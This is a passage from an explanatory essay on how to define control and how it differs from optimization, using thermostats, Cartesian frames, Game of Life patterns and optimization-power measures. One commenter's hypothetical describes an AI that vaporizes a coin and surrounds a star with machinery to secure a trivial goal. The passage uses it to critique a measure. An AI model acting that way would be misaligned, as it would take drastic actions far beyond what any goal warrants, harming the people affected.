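Garrabrant's account also appears to conflict with the feedback account. Kennaway held that a controller must sense the variable it controls, but Garrabrant proves that, except in degenerate frames, no agent can observe what it controls. He defines an agent as able to observe S if, for any two of its options, it also has one that amounts to "do the first if S is true and the second if S is false". If Ann controlled the light and could also observe it in this sense, she would need an option that amounted to "if the light is on, do what makes it off, and if it is off, do what makes it on", and no world in the table could result from that option.

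Specifying when each fact holds removes most of the conflict. A thermostat senses the temperature at noon and affects the temperature at 12:05. Garrabrant himself took the theorem as a hint that the facts an agent can observe come before the facts it controls.

### More options, more control

Adding a row can never take control away, because the old rows are still there. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a driver who can take the highway, which is always fast, or a seaside road, which has a good view only when the sun is out. By Garrabrant's definition, she can prevent a view but can't ensure one. Then she discovers a country road that is as fast as the highway and has a nice view in any weather, which gives her control over whether she gets a view.

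Control can also come from combining options that give none separately. Garrabrant at first claimed that an agent who could choose which of two frames to be in would control exactly the facts that it controlled in one or the other, but deleted the claim after Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample. The counterexample amounts to two switchboards for one light. Somebody using the first board can guarantee that the light is on but not that it is off, and somebody using the second can guarantee only that it is off. Neither board alone gives control of the light, but being able to choose between them does.

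This may explain why it is often hard to say which part of an organisation controls something. If one department can only approve a project and another can only cancel it, neither controls whether the project goes ahead, but a manager who can choose which department handles the project does control that.

### The price of "whatever else happens"

Removing a column can't take control away either, but adding one can. Garrabrant extends the umbrella example with a meteor that may hit the Earth before the agent is born. Every row now contains the meteor world. The agent controls nothing, because no option can ensure a fact that is false in that world or prevent one that is true in it.

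He deals with this in two ways. The agent can still ensure the weaker fact that *if there is no meteor*, it carries an umbrella. Or we can assume that there is no meteor, which deletes that column and restores the agent's control. Both seem reasonable, but somebody has to decide which columns to delete. A gunner controls which target the shell hits only if we ignore duds, earthquakes and sudden gusts of wind. If we delete every column but one, any difference the agent's choice makes counts as control. For instance, Ann controls the light once we assume that Bob's switch is up. On this account, influence is control with everything else held fixed, and how much more than influence we require depends on how many environments we leave in the table.

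A less drastic remedy is to require only a high probability of success. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) introduces "manageability", which an agent has over a fact if the agent can ensure that fact with some stated certainty θ, given how other agents behave. Suppose Bob's switch is up 90% of the time, whatever Ann does. If Ann puts her switch up, the light has a 90% chance of being on, and if she puts it down, the light has a 90% chance of being off. At θ = 0.9 she can ensure either outcome, although she can ensure neither under the strict definition.

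If we define control this way, θ has to be above one half. Otherwise, somebody who tosses a fair coin will count as both ensuring and preventing heads with the same toss. The dice thrower fails at any sensible threshold, since the probability of a double six is only 1 in 36. But this definition requires probabilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues list adding them to the framework as future work.

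### Control without a list of options

In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Alex Flint (2021), who had earlier written *The ground of optimization*, found a way to ask about control without first deciding who the agent is or what it can do. Flint starts with a patch of space. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, an "on" cell stays on only if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an "off" cell turns on only if exactly three are. People have used these rules to build working computers out of patterns of cells.

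Flint's "control question" concerns a grid of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. Someone may set every cell in a square of 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ cells in the top-left corner, which is one in every hundred billion billion of the grid's cells. All the other cells start at random, and the person can't see them before filling the square. The question is whether the person can fill it so that after 10⁶⁰ steps the entire grid resembles a giant smiley face.

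We can still draw this as a table, with a row for each way of filling the square and a column for each way of filling the rest. But the rows are now all the arrangements that the physics allows, so we don't have to judge what an agent is free to do. Preventing a smiley face is presumably easy, since hardly any pattern would produce one, but finding a row that ensures one is hard.

Strictly speaking, no such row exists, because every row contains at least one failure, as in the meteor problem. Replying to Flint, Kennaway pointed out that the random cells might by chance form a copy of the square's own pattern in the opposite corner, rotated by 180 degrees, with nothing else on the grid. The whole grid would then look the same upside down. Because the rules treat every direction alike, it would stay that way forever and could never become a smiley face, which looks different upside down. Charlie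 Steiner, another reader, imagined a rival pattern designed to make a frown.

Flint therefore changed the question to require success for at least 99% of the ways of filling the rest of the grid. In an appendix he suggests 1%, which still seems far more than luck could achieve. Rivals should be rare at either threshold. Oscar Cunningham's rule of thumb is that a random area of A cells probably contains any given pattern of up to about log₂ A cells. For 10⁶⁰ cells, that limit is about 199 cells, roughly a 14-by-14 square, which is too small for anything clever.

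Once the rest of the starting grid is fixed, nearly all final grids can't be produced by any pattern in the square. There are 2^(10⁴⁰) ways to fill the square, each leading to exactly one final grid, but there are 2^(10⁶⁰) possible final grids. Some grids can't arise from any earlier grid at all. Flint therefore requires only that the final grid be close to the target, and that the target have a short description.

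Ashby's law doesn't rule this out in Life, even though the random cells supply almost 10⁶⁰ bits of disturbance and the square can supply only 10⁴⁰ bits of response, because many different grids lead to the same next grid, as with the marble in the bowl. The law restricts controllers much more in our own universe, where the basic laws of classical and quantum mechanics are reversible and so keep different states different. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, concluded in his reply to Flint that under reversible physics the task must be impossible on average, and that a pattern could succeed only if its environment were special in some way, such as being mostly empty. Another reader described what was missing as fuel. To bring one part of the world into a known state, a controller has to make some other part less predictable, and the same matter can't usually be both the fuel and the thing being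 arranged.

### Does the pattern have to think?

One plausible way to show that the answer to the control question is yes would be to build an AI inside the square. It would sense its surroundings, form hypotheses, and act to clear the grid and draw the face. Flint hypothesizes that every successful pattern would work in roughly this way, using perception, cognition and action that are "recognizably AI-like".

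An exploding supernova also affects a region much larger than itself, without any cognition. Flint excludes it by requiring that patterns of the relevant kind be able to arrange matter into any simple shape, of which a smiley face is only one example. A supernova can't do this, and neither can an avalanche, because neither could have produced a different shape on demand. This requirement restores a choice of outcomes, which Dennett's strong sense of control required but the smiley face alone doesn't.

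Several readers doubted the hypothesis. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, observed that trees and bacteria started small and have radically reshaped the Earth. Flint was happy to count them, and said he had almost called his idea "the life hypothesis". Ngo answered that this was a highly nonstandard use of the term "AI". Counting them is also hard to reconcile with excluding supernovas, since bacteria can transform a planet but nobody has seen them arrange one into a chosen shape.

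Donald Hobson proposed a replicator that could, an unintelligent machine that would copy itself across the grid, keep track of its position, and switch itself on or off according to where it was in the picture. Something like a moving wall might go ahead of it and destroy whatever was in the way. A reader called itaibn0 similarly argued that the random part of the grid would settle into debris that is statistically much the same everywhere. If any method of clearing the debris works, it should work across the whole grid, so the designer can build it into the starting pattern. Finding the method may take great intelligence, but the pattern itself would need very little, much as a rocket needs less intelligence than its designers.

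Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly, yet a small device that rearranged the cosmos would seem to need something like an AI. But itaibn0 pointed out that matter is spread evenly only at the largest scales. At smaller scales the universe contains stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is useful because it can deal with such variety.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher, pointed out that the designer in Flint's question knows the rules of Life and knows that the other cells start at random, so the pattern never has to learn anything. She suggested starting the rest of the grid with regularities for the pattern to discover. The hypothesis looks more plausible with that change, but it then concerns only control in unfamiliar surroundings.

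### Clearing the ash

Whether any pattern, intelligent or not, can answer the original question depends on whether it can clear away what hobbyists call ash, the scatter of small still or repeating patterns that a random region of Life soon settles into. A machine must do this before it can draw on the grid. Cunningham tried slowly firing gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally, into a field of ash along twenty adjacent lanes. He hoped that each collision would destroy more ash than it made and so carve a path. Another reader, who had tried the same thing with devices that emit gliders, described the result they both got as a "stalagmite of ash".

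Sensing is just as difficult. A commenter on the Alignment Newsletter, which had summarised Flint's post, noted that the only way to examine ash is to fire something at it, which changes the ash, generally makes it grow, and sends stray gliders back at the machine. The commenter concluded that the problem of clearing a large area could not be solved. A contributor to the forum thread *Life inside the game of life* argued that self-copying machines only need a cleaning method that fails less than half the time, because their number will then still increase on average. Producing a recognisable face might require a lower failure rate.

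Dave Greene, another Life enthusiast, later told Flint's readers that nobody had entirely proven a way of clearing ash, but that a workable one looked much more likely than it had a year earlier. He cited experiments from October 2021. The method wouldn't be foolproof, but he thought it might be reliable enough for an extremely slow smiley-face builder to succeed more than 99% of the time.

On an empty grid, construction is far more advanced. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* traces the work to a suggestion by the mathematician Adam Goucher that a few gliders could collide to form a universal constructor, a machine that builds whatever its instructions describe. The distance between the machine and one last glider could encode the whole blueprint. This is extreme open-loop action, since the outcome depends entirely on where the gliders start.

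But even a universal constructor can't build everything. In January 2022, in the forum thread *Unproven conjectures*, Ilkka Törmä announced a pattern that can arise only from itself and that can be part of a still life, a pattern that never changes. This answered a question Conway had asked in 1992. *29-year-old Conway conjecture settled* reports that the smallest still life containing Törmä's pattern has 306 cells, and that colliding gliders can make every strict still life of up to 20 cells. The discovery limits control in Life, because if Törmä's pattern isn't on the grid at the start, no way of filling Flint's square will put it there.

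### Physics in which nothing is safe

Dominik Janzing, a physicist, asked whether there could be a world without such limits. He called a physics "physically universal" if, for any operation on any finite region, some arrangement of the surroundings will carry it out. An operation is a rule that gives a final state for each state the region might start in. Two cells that can each be on or off have 4 possible states, so there are 4⁴ = 256 operations on them. One swaps the two cells, and another turns both off whatever they were before. For each of the 256, there must be a single way to set the cells outside so that, left to run, they perform the operation by some later time from any of the four starting states.

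Life isn't physically universal, because no surroundings can produce Törmä's pattern in a region that lacks it. Luke Schaeffer later constructed an automaton and proved that it is physically universal. Its rules are reversible, so wiping a region moves the information in it into the surroundings rather than destroying it.

In a physically universal world like Schaeffer's, a region's surroundings control every fact about it that could be either true or false, in exactly Garrabrant's sense. Some arrangements of the surroundings make the fact true whatever the region held before, and others make it false. This applies to every finite region, wherever an observer draws its boundary. One of Flint's readers had hoped to hold back the ash with a wall that would protect everything on one side from anything on the other. In such a world, no wall could do that against every possible arrangement of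 the cells beyond it, and no controller could be permanently secure against its surroundings.

However, Janzing's definition gives the surroundings a great advantage. In Flint's question, somebody sets a tiny square exactly and everything else is random. Under Janzing's definition, the surroundings may have to be exactly right over an area much larger than the region, and the definition doesn't specify how they would get that way. Suppose that in such a world some dust drifts by chance into the one arrangement that wipes a computer's memory. It would have wiped the memory whatever the computer had stored, and in a different arrangement the same dust would have filled it with data. If we count the possible arrangements as options, the dust controls whether the memory is blank, even though it got there by chance, like the driftwood under the sluice gate.

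## How does control differ from optimization?

The dust that wipes the computer's memory produces a very unlikely result, but nothing steered the dust into place. It may therefore lack optimization. A thermostat keeps a room at temperatures that somebody prefers and that would be rare without it, while the dust and the driftwood serve no preference. If so, a definition of optimization would provide most of a definition of control. But optimization has no settled definition either, and *Defining optimization*, a research group's page on the question, lists finding one among the group's core research problems.

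### Hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that needs two ingredients. One is a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. The other is a measure of how likely each outcome would be if nothing were optimizing. Then

optimization power = −log₂ (share of outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely states, and a process reaches a state that only three others match or beat. Chance would produce a result at least this good 4 times in 1,024, or once in 256, so the process scores log₂ 256 = 8 bits. Reaching the very best state scores 10 bits and reaching the worst scores zero. (A state picked at random scores about 1.4 bits on average, so low scores mean little.)

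The ranking corrects a fault in the entropy measures. A controller whose sensor is always wrong makes a bit perfectly predictable, but leaves it at 1 when somebody wanted 0. It scores zero for optimization even though it gets the maximum score for reducing entropy.

However, every outcome is the best one on some ranking, even a village flattened by an avalanche. Yudkowsky answered that we should attribute preferences to a system only if doing so shortens our description of what happens. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. Describing a system as an optimizer becomes useful when we can't predict its steps in detail but can still predict where it will end up. We therefore shouldn't attribute preferences to the avalanche, because the slope and the snow explain its path at least as well as a wish to destroy houses would.

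Yudkowsky acknowledged that this test depends on what the observer knows. A powerful enough mind could predict a human brain as a set of moving parts, without mentioning what the person wanted. That makes the test awkward as a criterion for control, because a thermostat doesn't stop controlling a room when an engineer learns to predict every click of its switch.

Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* found cases where the number of bits seems wrong. One imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then surrounds a star with machinery to keep checking that the coin is gone. This scores only about one bit, because the coin already had an even chance of not landing heads. Another commenter considered a program that must output ten million bits. If the bits must all be the same, only two outputs qualify, so success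 scores 9,999,999 bits. If the bits must play as a pleasant song, far more outputs qualify, so success scores less, although writing a pleasant song is much harder.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we immediately see a short program that does it. It would be harder than the song for a process that had to guess blindly. That seems right, but it means the measure reflects only how rare a success is, not how much work it took. A later commenter suggested calling the first "power" and the second "effort".

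The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another, since it uses only their order. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) looks at ways to include the size of the improvement. One way is to measure each outcome's value relative to the worst outcome on the list. But adding an even worse outcome to the list then changes the score, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

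### Returning to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and that keeps this tendency when perturbed. This definition doesn't require a ranking. Flint looks mainly at how well the system recovers, whereas Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the result is.

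One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x, then repeatedly works out the slope of (x² − 2)² and takes a small step downhill. If somebody changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the next estimate is 2.916, and the program still ends at 1.414. Few programs would recover from this kind of interference. This one doesn't recover from every number the computer can store, although Flint says it does. From −1 it goes to −1.414, and from 30 it jumps to about −78 and then moves further and further from zero. The example does illustrate Flint's more general point that the range of states from which a system can recover is always limited.

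A satellite is not an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. Billiard balls are not one either, because moving one ball changes where the others stop. A capped bottle of water also fails to qualify, because if a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. The marble in the bowl qualifies, and so does the snow on a mountainside, which ends up in the valley from almost anywhere on the slope. Flint accepts a ball in a valley as a weak example. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom makes the example stronger, because the robot can lift the ball over a fence.

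The Game of Life provides cases simple enough to check exactly. A block, which is a two-by-two square of "on" cells, never changes, much like the bottle cap. A glider resembles the satellite, because a collision can send it off in a new direction and it won't return to its old path. But if a glider hits a seven-cell pattern called an eater at the right angle, the eater destroys the glider and returns to its original shape within a few steps. A grid with an eater and a line of suitably spaced gliders flying towards it therefore ends up containing only the eater, however many gliders there were.

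But the block meets the same standard. A single "on" cell with no neighbours dies at the next step. On a 100 by 100 grid whose edges wrap around, there are at least 9,964 places where a stray cell would not affect the block. Each of those starting grids ends up with only the block, and the grid recovers again if somebody later adds another isolated cell. Almost any unchanging pattern qualifies in this way, and so does an empty grid. To exclude them, the definition would need to specify which perturbations matter and how large a basin must be compared with its target.

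The eater influences what happens to the gliders, because they would fly on without it, but the block has no influence on the stray cell, which would die anyway. This difference isn't part of Flint's definition.

Flint deliberately avoids asking which part of a system does the optimizing. A person who is making money needs a working liver, but Flint thinks asking whether the liver is an optimizer is a mistake, like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Perhaps the largest difference between the two concepts is that "optimizing system" describes a whole, including the thing that changes, whereas control is a relation between one part and another. Calling a house and its thermostat an optimizing system therefore doesn't specify which part controls which.

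Flint offers two further measures that bring the concepts closer together. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot moving a vase divides this way, but a tree doesn't, even though it regrows after being cut down. Retargetability is how small a change would give the system a different target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory would send the vase to another place, while moving the bottom of a valley takes a lot of digging. A thermostat scores well on both measures, since it is separate from the air it warms and turning the dial changes its target. We might then define a controller as the optimizing part of a dual, retargetable system. But retargetability doesn't seem essential, because a thermostat with a jammed dial still keeps the room warm.

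### Trying many things or doing one

Yudkowsky's measure compares what happened with a space of possibilities. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argued that such spaces come in two very different kinds, which people who talk about "optimizers" often confuse.

His example of selection is simulated annealing, in which a program repeatedly changes a candidate solution and scores the result. The program can try any candidate, a bad one wastes only time, and only the final answer matters. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies along a single path, where each turn affects which turns it can make later. *Control vs Selection: Civilisation is best at control, but navigating AGI requires selection* illustrates the contrast by imagining a device that could teleport its user to any point in space and back. The user could find the missile's target by selection, visiting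 one place after another until they reached it.

The house with six kinds of weather and an on/off heater shows why this matters for measurement. An engineer at a desk can compare all 64 rules for running the heater, so there is no dispute about which alternatives to count. Only one rule keeps the house between 18 and 22°C in every kind of weather, so choosing it scores log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

Once the engineer has installed the heater, it acts on one night at a time. On a freezing night it comes on, and the house is at 18°C instead of 12°C. Compared with a heater switched on or off by a coin toss, which would reach 18°C half the time, its optimization power is 1 bit. Compared with a heater that stays off, its optimization power is infinite, because the house would never have reached 18°C. On a warm night the heater does nothing, and by this second comparison it scores zero. Demski's point was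 that a controller's optimization power depends on a judgment about what would have happened otherwise, which we can't get from what actually happened.

Demski tried several ways of turning the contrast into a definition. Selectors seem to get perfect feedback about each option, while controllers learn the full result too late to use it. But many search programs work with noisy scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. He also considered defining control by whether earlier choices affect later ones. His counterexample is a gambler choosing between slot machines with fixed but unknown odds. No pull changes the odds of the next, but every result adds to or subtracts from the gambler's total, and Demski considers this control. That led him to the definition he thought best so far: in selection only the final result matters, while in control each step matters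 as it happens. He still wasn't satisfied, because evolution is a clear case of selection and yet seems to happen in real time.

Selection and control also occur inside each other. A chess program is a controller because it can't take back its moves, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible continuations. A search program can also be in a controller's position, if testing a candidate takes so many resources that the program must choose carefully what to test next. Selection can also occur without control. One of Yudkowsky's commenters described a vastly intelligent AI with sensors and power but no way of affecting anything outside itself. It could select excellent plans but couldn't carry them out.

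Demski didn't provide a measure of "control power", but he suggested that somebody might invent one that scored bottle caps very low and thermostats high, whether or not the thermostat did any searching.

### Optimizing things far away

Even a rock can look like an optimizer if we are free to choose its goal, because we can draw a boundary around it and define the goal as whatever it does. The proposal called optimization at a distance rules this out by counting only effects on things many intermediate steps away from the supposed optimizer, in space or time. For example, a person planning a party takes actions now that affect an evening weeks away. The optimizer's own future also counts as far away, so a bacterium swimming towards food can qualify.

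Distance also helps with the problem of where to draw boundaries. Molecules in a person's skin constantly bump into molecules of air, but hardly any of this affects anything far away, except through a few totals such as temperature and pressure. Under the proposal, only information that reaches distant things counts as an action. Whether we draw the boundary at a driver's skin or at the outside of the car then matters much less, because the same information about steering crosses both.

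A theorem shows that if the actual world differs from a comparison world only in such an optimizer's output, the optimizer can't apply more bits to a distant target than it applies to that output. For example, someone who sets ten switches that are set at random in the comparison world applies at most 10 bits, so any outcome they can guarantee must have had a probability of at least 1 in 1,024 under the random settings. But if the switches stay off in the comparison world, the theorem sets no limit, and flipping a single switch may produce an outcome that had no chance of happening.

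Distance alone is too weak a test for control. A landslide that dams a river changes the fields downstream for centuries, but it isn't a controller, because it would have done nothing different if the river had run along the other side of the valley. The proposal so far gives only some necessary conditions. It doesn't specify which boundaries are natural, and it lacks a requirement that the optimization survive changes in the surroundings. That requirement is very close to the feedback account's treatment of disturbances.

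### A faster program

The program that speeds up code looks like a case of optimization without control. Suppose 1,024 equally likely versions of a program all produce the same output, and the optimizer finds one that only three others match or beat for speed. It has applied 8 bits of optimization to the program's running time and none to its output. The optimizer's control doesn't extend beyond the code, which Benson-Tilsen calls non-transmission of control. By contrast, when a general gives orders to a commander, who gives orders to the troops, the general's control passes to the troops.

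The extra speed can still matter a lot in some settings. If two trading programs compete to place an order first, making one faster can decide who gets the shares.

But the example doesn't really separate optimization from control. The optimizer optimizes the running time and, if it measures the time and keeps adjusting the code, arguably controls it too. It neither optimizes nor controls what people do with the answers. The example does show that neither word means much until we say which variable we mean. The AI with no way of acting is a better case of optimization without control, since it selects plans but affects nothing.

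### An air conditioner that loses

Benson-Tilsen gave the opposite case of an air conditioner in a room where somebody has set the thermostat to 90°F. He said the air conditioner has very little optimization power over the temperature, because it barely changes the temperature, but a noticeable "control amplitude", because it makes the furnace work harder. By amplitude he meant the force of the control, and he counted both optimization power and the air conditioner as examples.

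The numbers here are illustrative, except for the 90°F setting. It is 50°F outside, and the house loses 0.25 kilowatts of heat for each degree of difference between inside and outside. The furnace supplies 10 kilowatts for each degree the room is below 90°F, up to 15 kilowatts. The air conditioner runs all the time.

| Heat the air conditioner removes | Furnace output | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|
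| None | 9.8 kW | 89.0°F |
| 2 kW | 11.7 kW | 88.8°F |
| 4 kW | 13.7 kW | 88.6°F |
| 6 kW | 15 kW (maximum) | 86°F |
| 10 kW | 15 kW (maximum) | 70°F |

A 2-kilowatt air conditioner cools the room by only a fifth of a degree, but it raises the furnace's output by 20%, from about 234 to 281 kilowatt-hours of heat a day. If the furnace had stayed at 9.8 kilowatts, the same air conditioner would have cooled the room by 8 degrees. The furnace offsets nearly all of the cooling, so the main effect is a higher fuel bill. Once the furnace reaches its maximum output, each further kilowatt of cooling lowers the temperature by 4 degrees.

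Whether the weak air conditioner has little optimization power depends on what we compare the room with. If we rank cooler rooms higher and treat every temperature from 50 to 90°F as equally likely, the extra fifth of a degree adds less than a hundredth of a bit. But we could instead compare the room with how warm it would be on other days with the furnace on and no air conditioner. If the outdoor temperature varies around 50°F with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the indoor temperature varies by only about a quarter of a degree. A room at 88.8°F is then cooler than it would be on roughly four days out of five, which scores 2.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a typical day. Benson-Tilsen was evidently thinking in degrees, which Yudkowsky's measure doesn't count.

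It is also doubtful that amplitude is a kind of control, because it seems to measure how hard something pushes, and things can push hard without controlling anything. If somebody removed the air conditioner and opened a window just far enough to lose the same 2 kilowatts, the furnace would work exactly as hard and burn as much fuel as before, but nobody would say that the window has some control over the temperature. The window is a disturbance, and a heater always has to do extra work to cancel a loss of heat. The air conditioner would switch off if the room ever cooled to its own setting, while the window would go on letting heat out.

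### Plus feedback, from inside, or separate?

Control could be defined as optimization plus feedback. This definition fits the thermostat, which senses the room's temperature and keeps it within a small preferred range. It excludes the marble, which senses nothing, and the engineer's calculations, whose feedback comes from figures on paper instead of the house. It also explains why people hesitate over the air conditioner, which has feedback but little success. The definition has trouble with the warm night when the heater stays off. The house would have been at 20°C anyway, so the heater achieved nothing that night, but most people would say that the thermostat was still in control. A defender can reply that we should judge the heater over all six kinds of weather. This is a good reply, but it replaces Yudkowsky's idea of optimization with something more like Flint's, which depends on how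 the system would cope with conditions that may not occur.

*Selection vs Control* suggests a different answer. At the end, Demski wondered whether selection and control are two ways of analysing the same things. We treat a chess program as a selector when we ask how it compares continuations, and as a controller when we ask how it does in a real game. On this view, control is optimization by a system that is inside the course of events and can't rewind it. This would cover a gunner with one shell, whom the feedback account struggled to include, because the gunner has to pick a good shot without trying the others first. But an avalanche also has only one path, so having only one path isn't enough to make something a controller. This view distinguishes control from selection only among things we already regard as optimizing, so we can't use it to decide which things those are.

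Control may be a separate relation that often accompanies optimization. Suppose a watchman can open or shut a gate and leaves it shut all night. The gate would have stayed shut without him, so he has made no outcome more likely and scores zero bits of optimization however we rank the outcomes. Yet he can ensure that the gate is open and can ensure that it is shut, which is all that Garrabrant's definition requires. We can say that he controls the gate without knowing what he prefers, whereas optimization makes no sense without a ranking or a target. This argument is convincing for the power to control, but it is much weaker for the thermostat, which follows a single rule and counts as a controller only because of the temperature it maintains.

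## When two systems affect each other, which one is in control?

The thermostat keeps the room at a steady temperature, but the room also affects the thermostat. The thermostat's switch opens when the air warms and closes when it cools. If control only means making something else change, the room controls the switch at least as reliably as the switch controls the room.

A participant in an online discussion of optimization credited John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, with the idea that the boundary between optimizer and environment is arbitrary. We can think of the thermostat as optimizing its environment, or of the environment as optimizing the thermostat. Another participant replied that they were looking for a particular kind of computation, in which a system stores goals and a model of the world and searches for actions that further the goals. Neither the thermostat nor the air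 around it does that. The reply may be right about optimization, but we still have no word for what the thermostat does to the room.

Formal models of learning agents have the same symmetry. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. It defines an environment in the same way, but with observations in place of actions. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" therefore turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. So if one side is in control, it must be because of what the two rules do.

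### Whose setting wins?

Perhaps the controller is the system whose setting the other ends up following. The thermostat's setting is its dial. The room's closest equivalent is the weather, which determines how warm the room would be without heating. The effects for the proportional heater with a gain of 99 are as follows.

| Change | Room temperature | Heating |
|---|---|---|
| Dial up by 1 degree | +0.99 | +0.99 |
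| Weather warmer by 1 degree | +0.01 | −0.99 |

The room's temperature follows the dial and barely changes with the weather, whereas the heating responds equally to both. This asymmetry disappears if the gain is only 1.

Powers's test for a controlled variable can't on its own settle whether the heater or the room is in control. A variable passes the test if it changes much less than it would if nothing were controlling it. If we held the room's temperature fixed and turned the dial up by one degree, the heating would rise by 99 degrees. When the room is free to warm, the heating rises by only 0.99 degrees. The room therefore cancels 99% of the dial's effect on the heating, just as the heater cancels 99% of the weather's effect on the room. The percentages match because they describe the same loop. By this measure alone, the room controls the heating as well as the heater controls the room.

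One way to identify the controller is to check which side varies its action to keep the result fixed. When the weather warms, the heating changes far more than the room temperature, so the thermostat is the controller. But this test works only if the disturbance comes from outside. If the weather stays the same and somebody turns the dial from 15 to 25°C, the room temperature and the heating both rise by 9.9 degrees, so the test doesn't show which side is in control.

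Following the settings also works when two controllers share a room. Suppose two machines can both heat and cool. The stronger one has a gain of 99 and is set to 22°C, the weaker one has a gain of 9 and is set to 18°C, and the room would be at 0°C without them. The room settles at about 21.5°C, with the strong machine adding 52.7 degrees and the weak one removing 31.2. Raising the strong machine's setting by one degree warms the room by 0.91 of a degree, while raising the weak machine's setting by one degree warms it by 0.08, so it seems natural to say that the strong machine has about eleven times as much control.

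However, the side with the higher gain is in control only while it has capacity to spare, so control can shift abruptly. If the strong machine could add no more than 30 degrees, it would run at its limit and the room would settle at 19.2°C. Turning its dial up would then do nothing, while each degree on the weak machine's dial would change the room's temperature by 0.9 degrees.

### Changing the terms of the interaction

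*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) looks for an asymmetry between a system and its surroundings that doesn't depend on which has the stronger effect on the other. One of its conditions for agency is that a system must be the active source of its interactions with its surroundings. The paper considers two ways of measuring this and rejects both.

Comparing how much energy each system supplies doesn't reliably identify the controller. A bird that lets the wind carry it towards a target supplies very little of the energy, yet gliding seems to be something the bird does. Statistical measures of influence are also unreliable. Gravity and the air dominate a person's descent from a cliff into the sea whether the person dives or falls. The physical difference lies in a split second at the edge, and a researcher would probably need a large sample of nearly identical jumps and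 falls to detect it.

Their own proposal, which they call interactional asymmetry, accepts that the physical coupling runs both ways. But an agent can alter some of the conditions under which the coupling takes place. In slightly simplified notation, they write:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during an interval T

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions on their interaction. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. In the third, p stands for the conditions in Q that the agent can change, and the change depends only on S. Before the dive, the diver stands on rock. A few muscle movements replace that interaction with free fall, although the same movements further from the edge would only have produced a hop.

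It is hard to say whether the thermostat passes. Its switch connects the furnace to the room and disconnects it, which changes how the room and the thermostat interact. But the switch moves only when the temperature moves it, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that the environment typically does not induce such changes. They allow for accidents (a gust slamming a window would be one) and require an agent to change the conditions systematically and repeatedly. Regularity alone can't be the difference, though, because a wooden door that swells shut every winter is also fairly systematic.

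Their condition does clearly identify the controller when a cat moves her kittens closer to warm them. The standard is the temperature range that a kitten needs, but the mother is in control because she changes the conditions that keep the kitten within that range. Asking who benefits is therefore the wrong way to find the controller.

Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia (2018), in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, object that this approach first sets the agent's boundary and then gives the agent certain variables to adjust. They think modulation belongs to the whole loop of agent and environment, and that the agent's boundary can move.

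Their model has three units (a sensor, a motor and an environment), each with two possible states. The environment affects the sensor, the sensor affects the motor, and the motor affects the environment. An extra link from the motor back to the sensor lets the sensor and motor alter their own input. The researchers calculated how integrated each group of units was, which is roughly how much more the whole group constrains its own past and future than its parts would if the group were cut in two.

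When the extra link was weak, all three units together formed the most integrated group, and no separate agent stood out. When it was strong, the sensor and motor formed the most integrated group, but they hardly responded to the environment. In between, at a link strength of about 1.1, the most integrated group alternated between these two. Aguilera and colleagues suggest that an agent is something whose boundary shifts in this way as it couples to and uncouples from its surroundings. They also evolved simulated agents to stay in the lit half of a two-square world, and found that those that solved a non-trivial version of the task were close to a similar transition.

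The model is tiny, and the researchers added the extra link to create an asymmetry, so the model doesn't show how asymmetries arise. But it does suggest that the question "which side is in control?" may have no answer while the two sides are working as one unit.

### Plasticity

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it later observes. Abel and colleagues define plasticity as the reverse, which is how much the agent's observations can influence its actions. Both definitions use directed information, which counts influence in one direction only:

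I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁…Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the number of bits that the X's so far add to what the earlier Y's already reveal about the next Y. Then

empowerment = max I(actions → observations), over the agents under consideration

plasticity = max I(observations → actions), over the environments under consideration

With only one agent and one environment, there is nothing to maximize, and the two formulas describe what actually flows each way. The agent's plasticity then equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players, Alice and Bob, who observe each other's actions. Having more chips lets Alice make more bets, which increases both her empowerment and how much her play can influence Bob's.

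They also prove that an agent can't maximize both quantities at once. Over the same n steps, empowerment plus plasticity can't exceed n times log₂ of the number of possible actions or possible observations, whichever is smaller. Over ten steps, an agent with two possible actions therefore has at most 10 bits to divide between empowerment and plasticity. The limit holds because the information flowing in the two directions adds up to the mutual information between the action and observation sequences, which can't be more than either sequence could carry. The limit applies only within a single period, so an agent could be highly plastic in one period and highly empowered in the next.

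Their example of the trade-off is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. At the other end, the lever completely controls the light. The mouse has the most to learn from the random light and learns nothing new from the one it fully controls.

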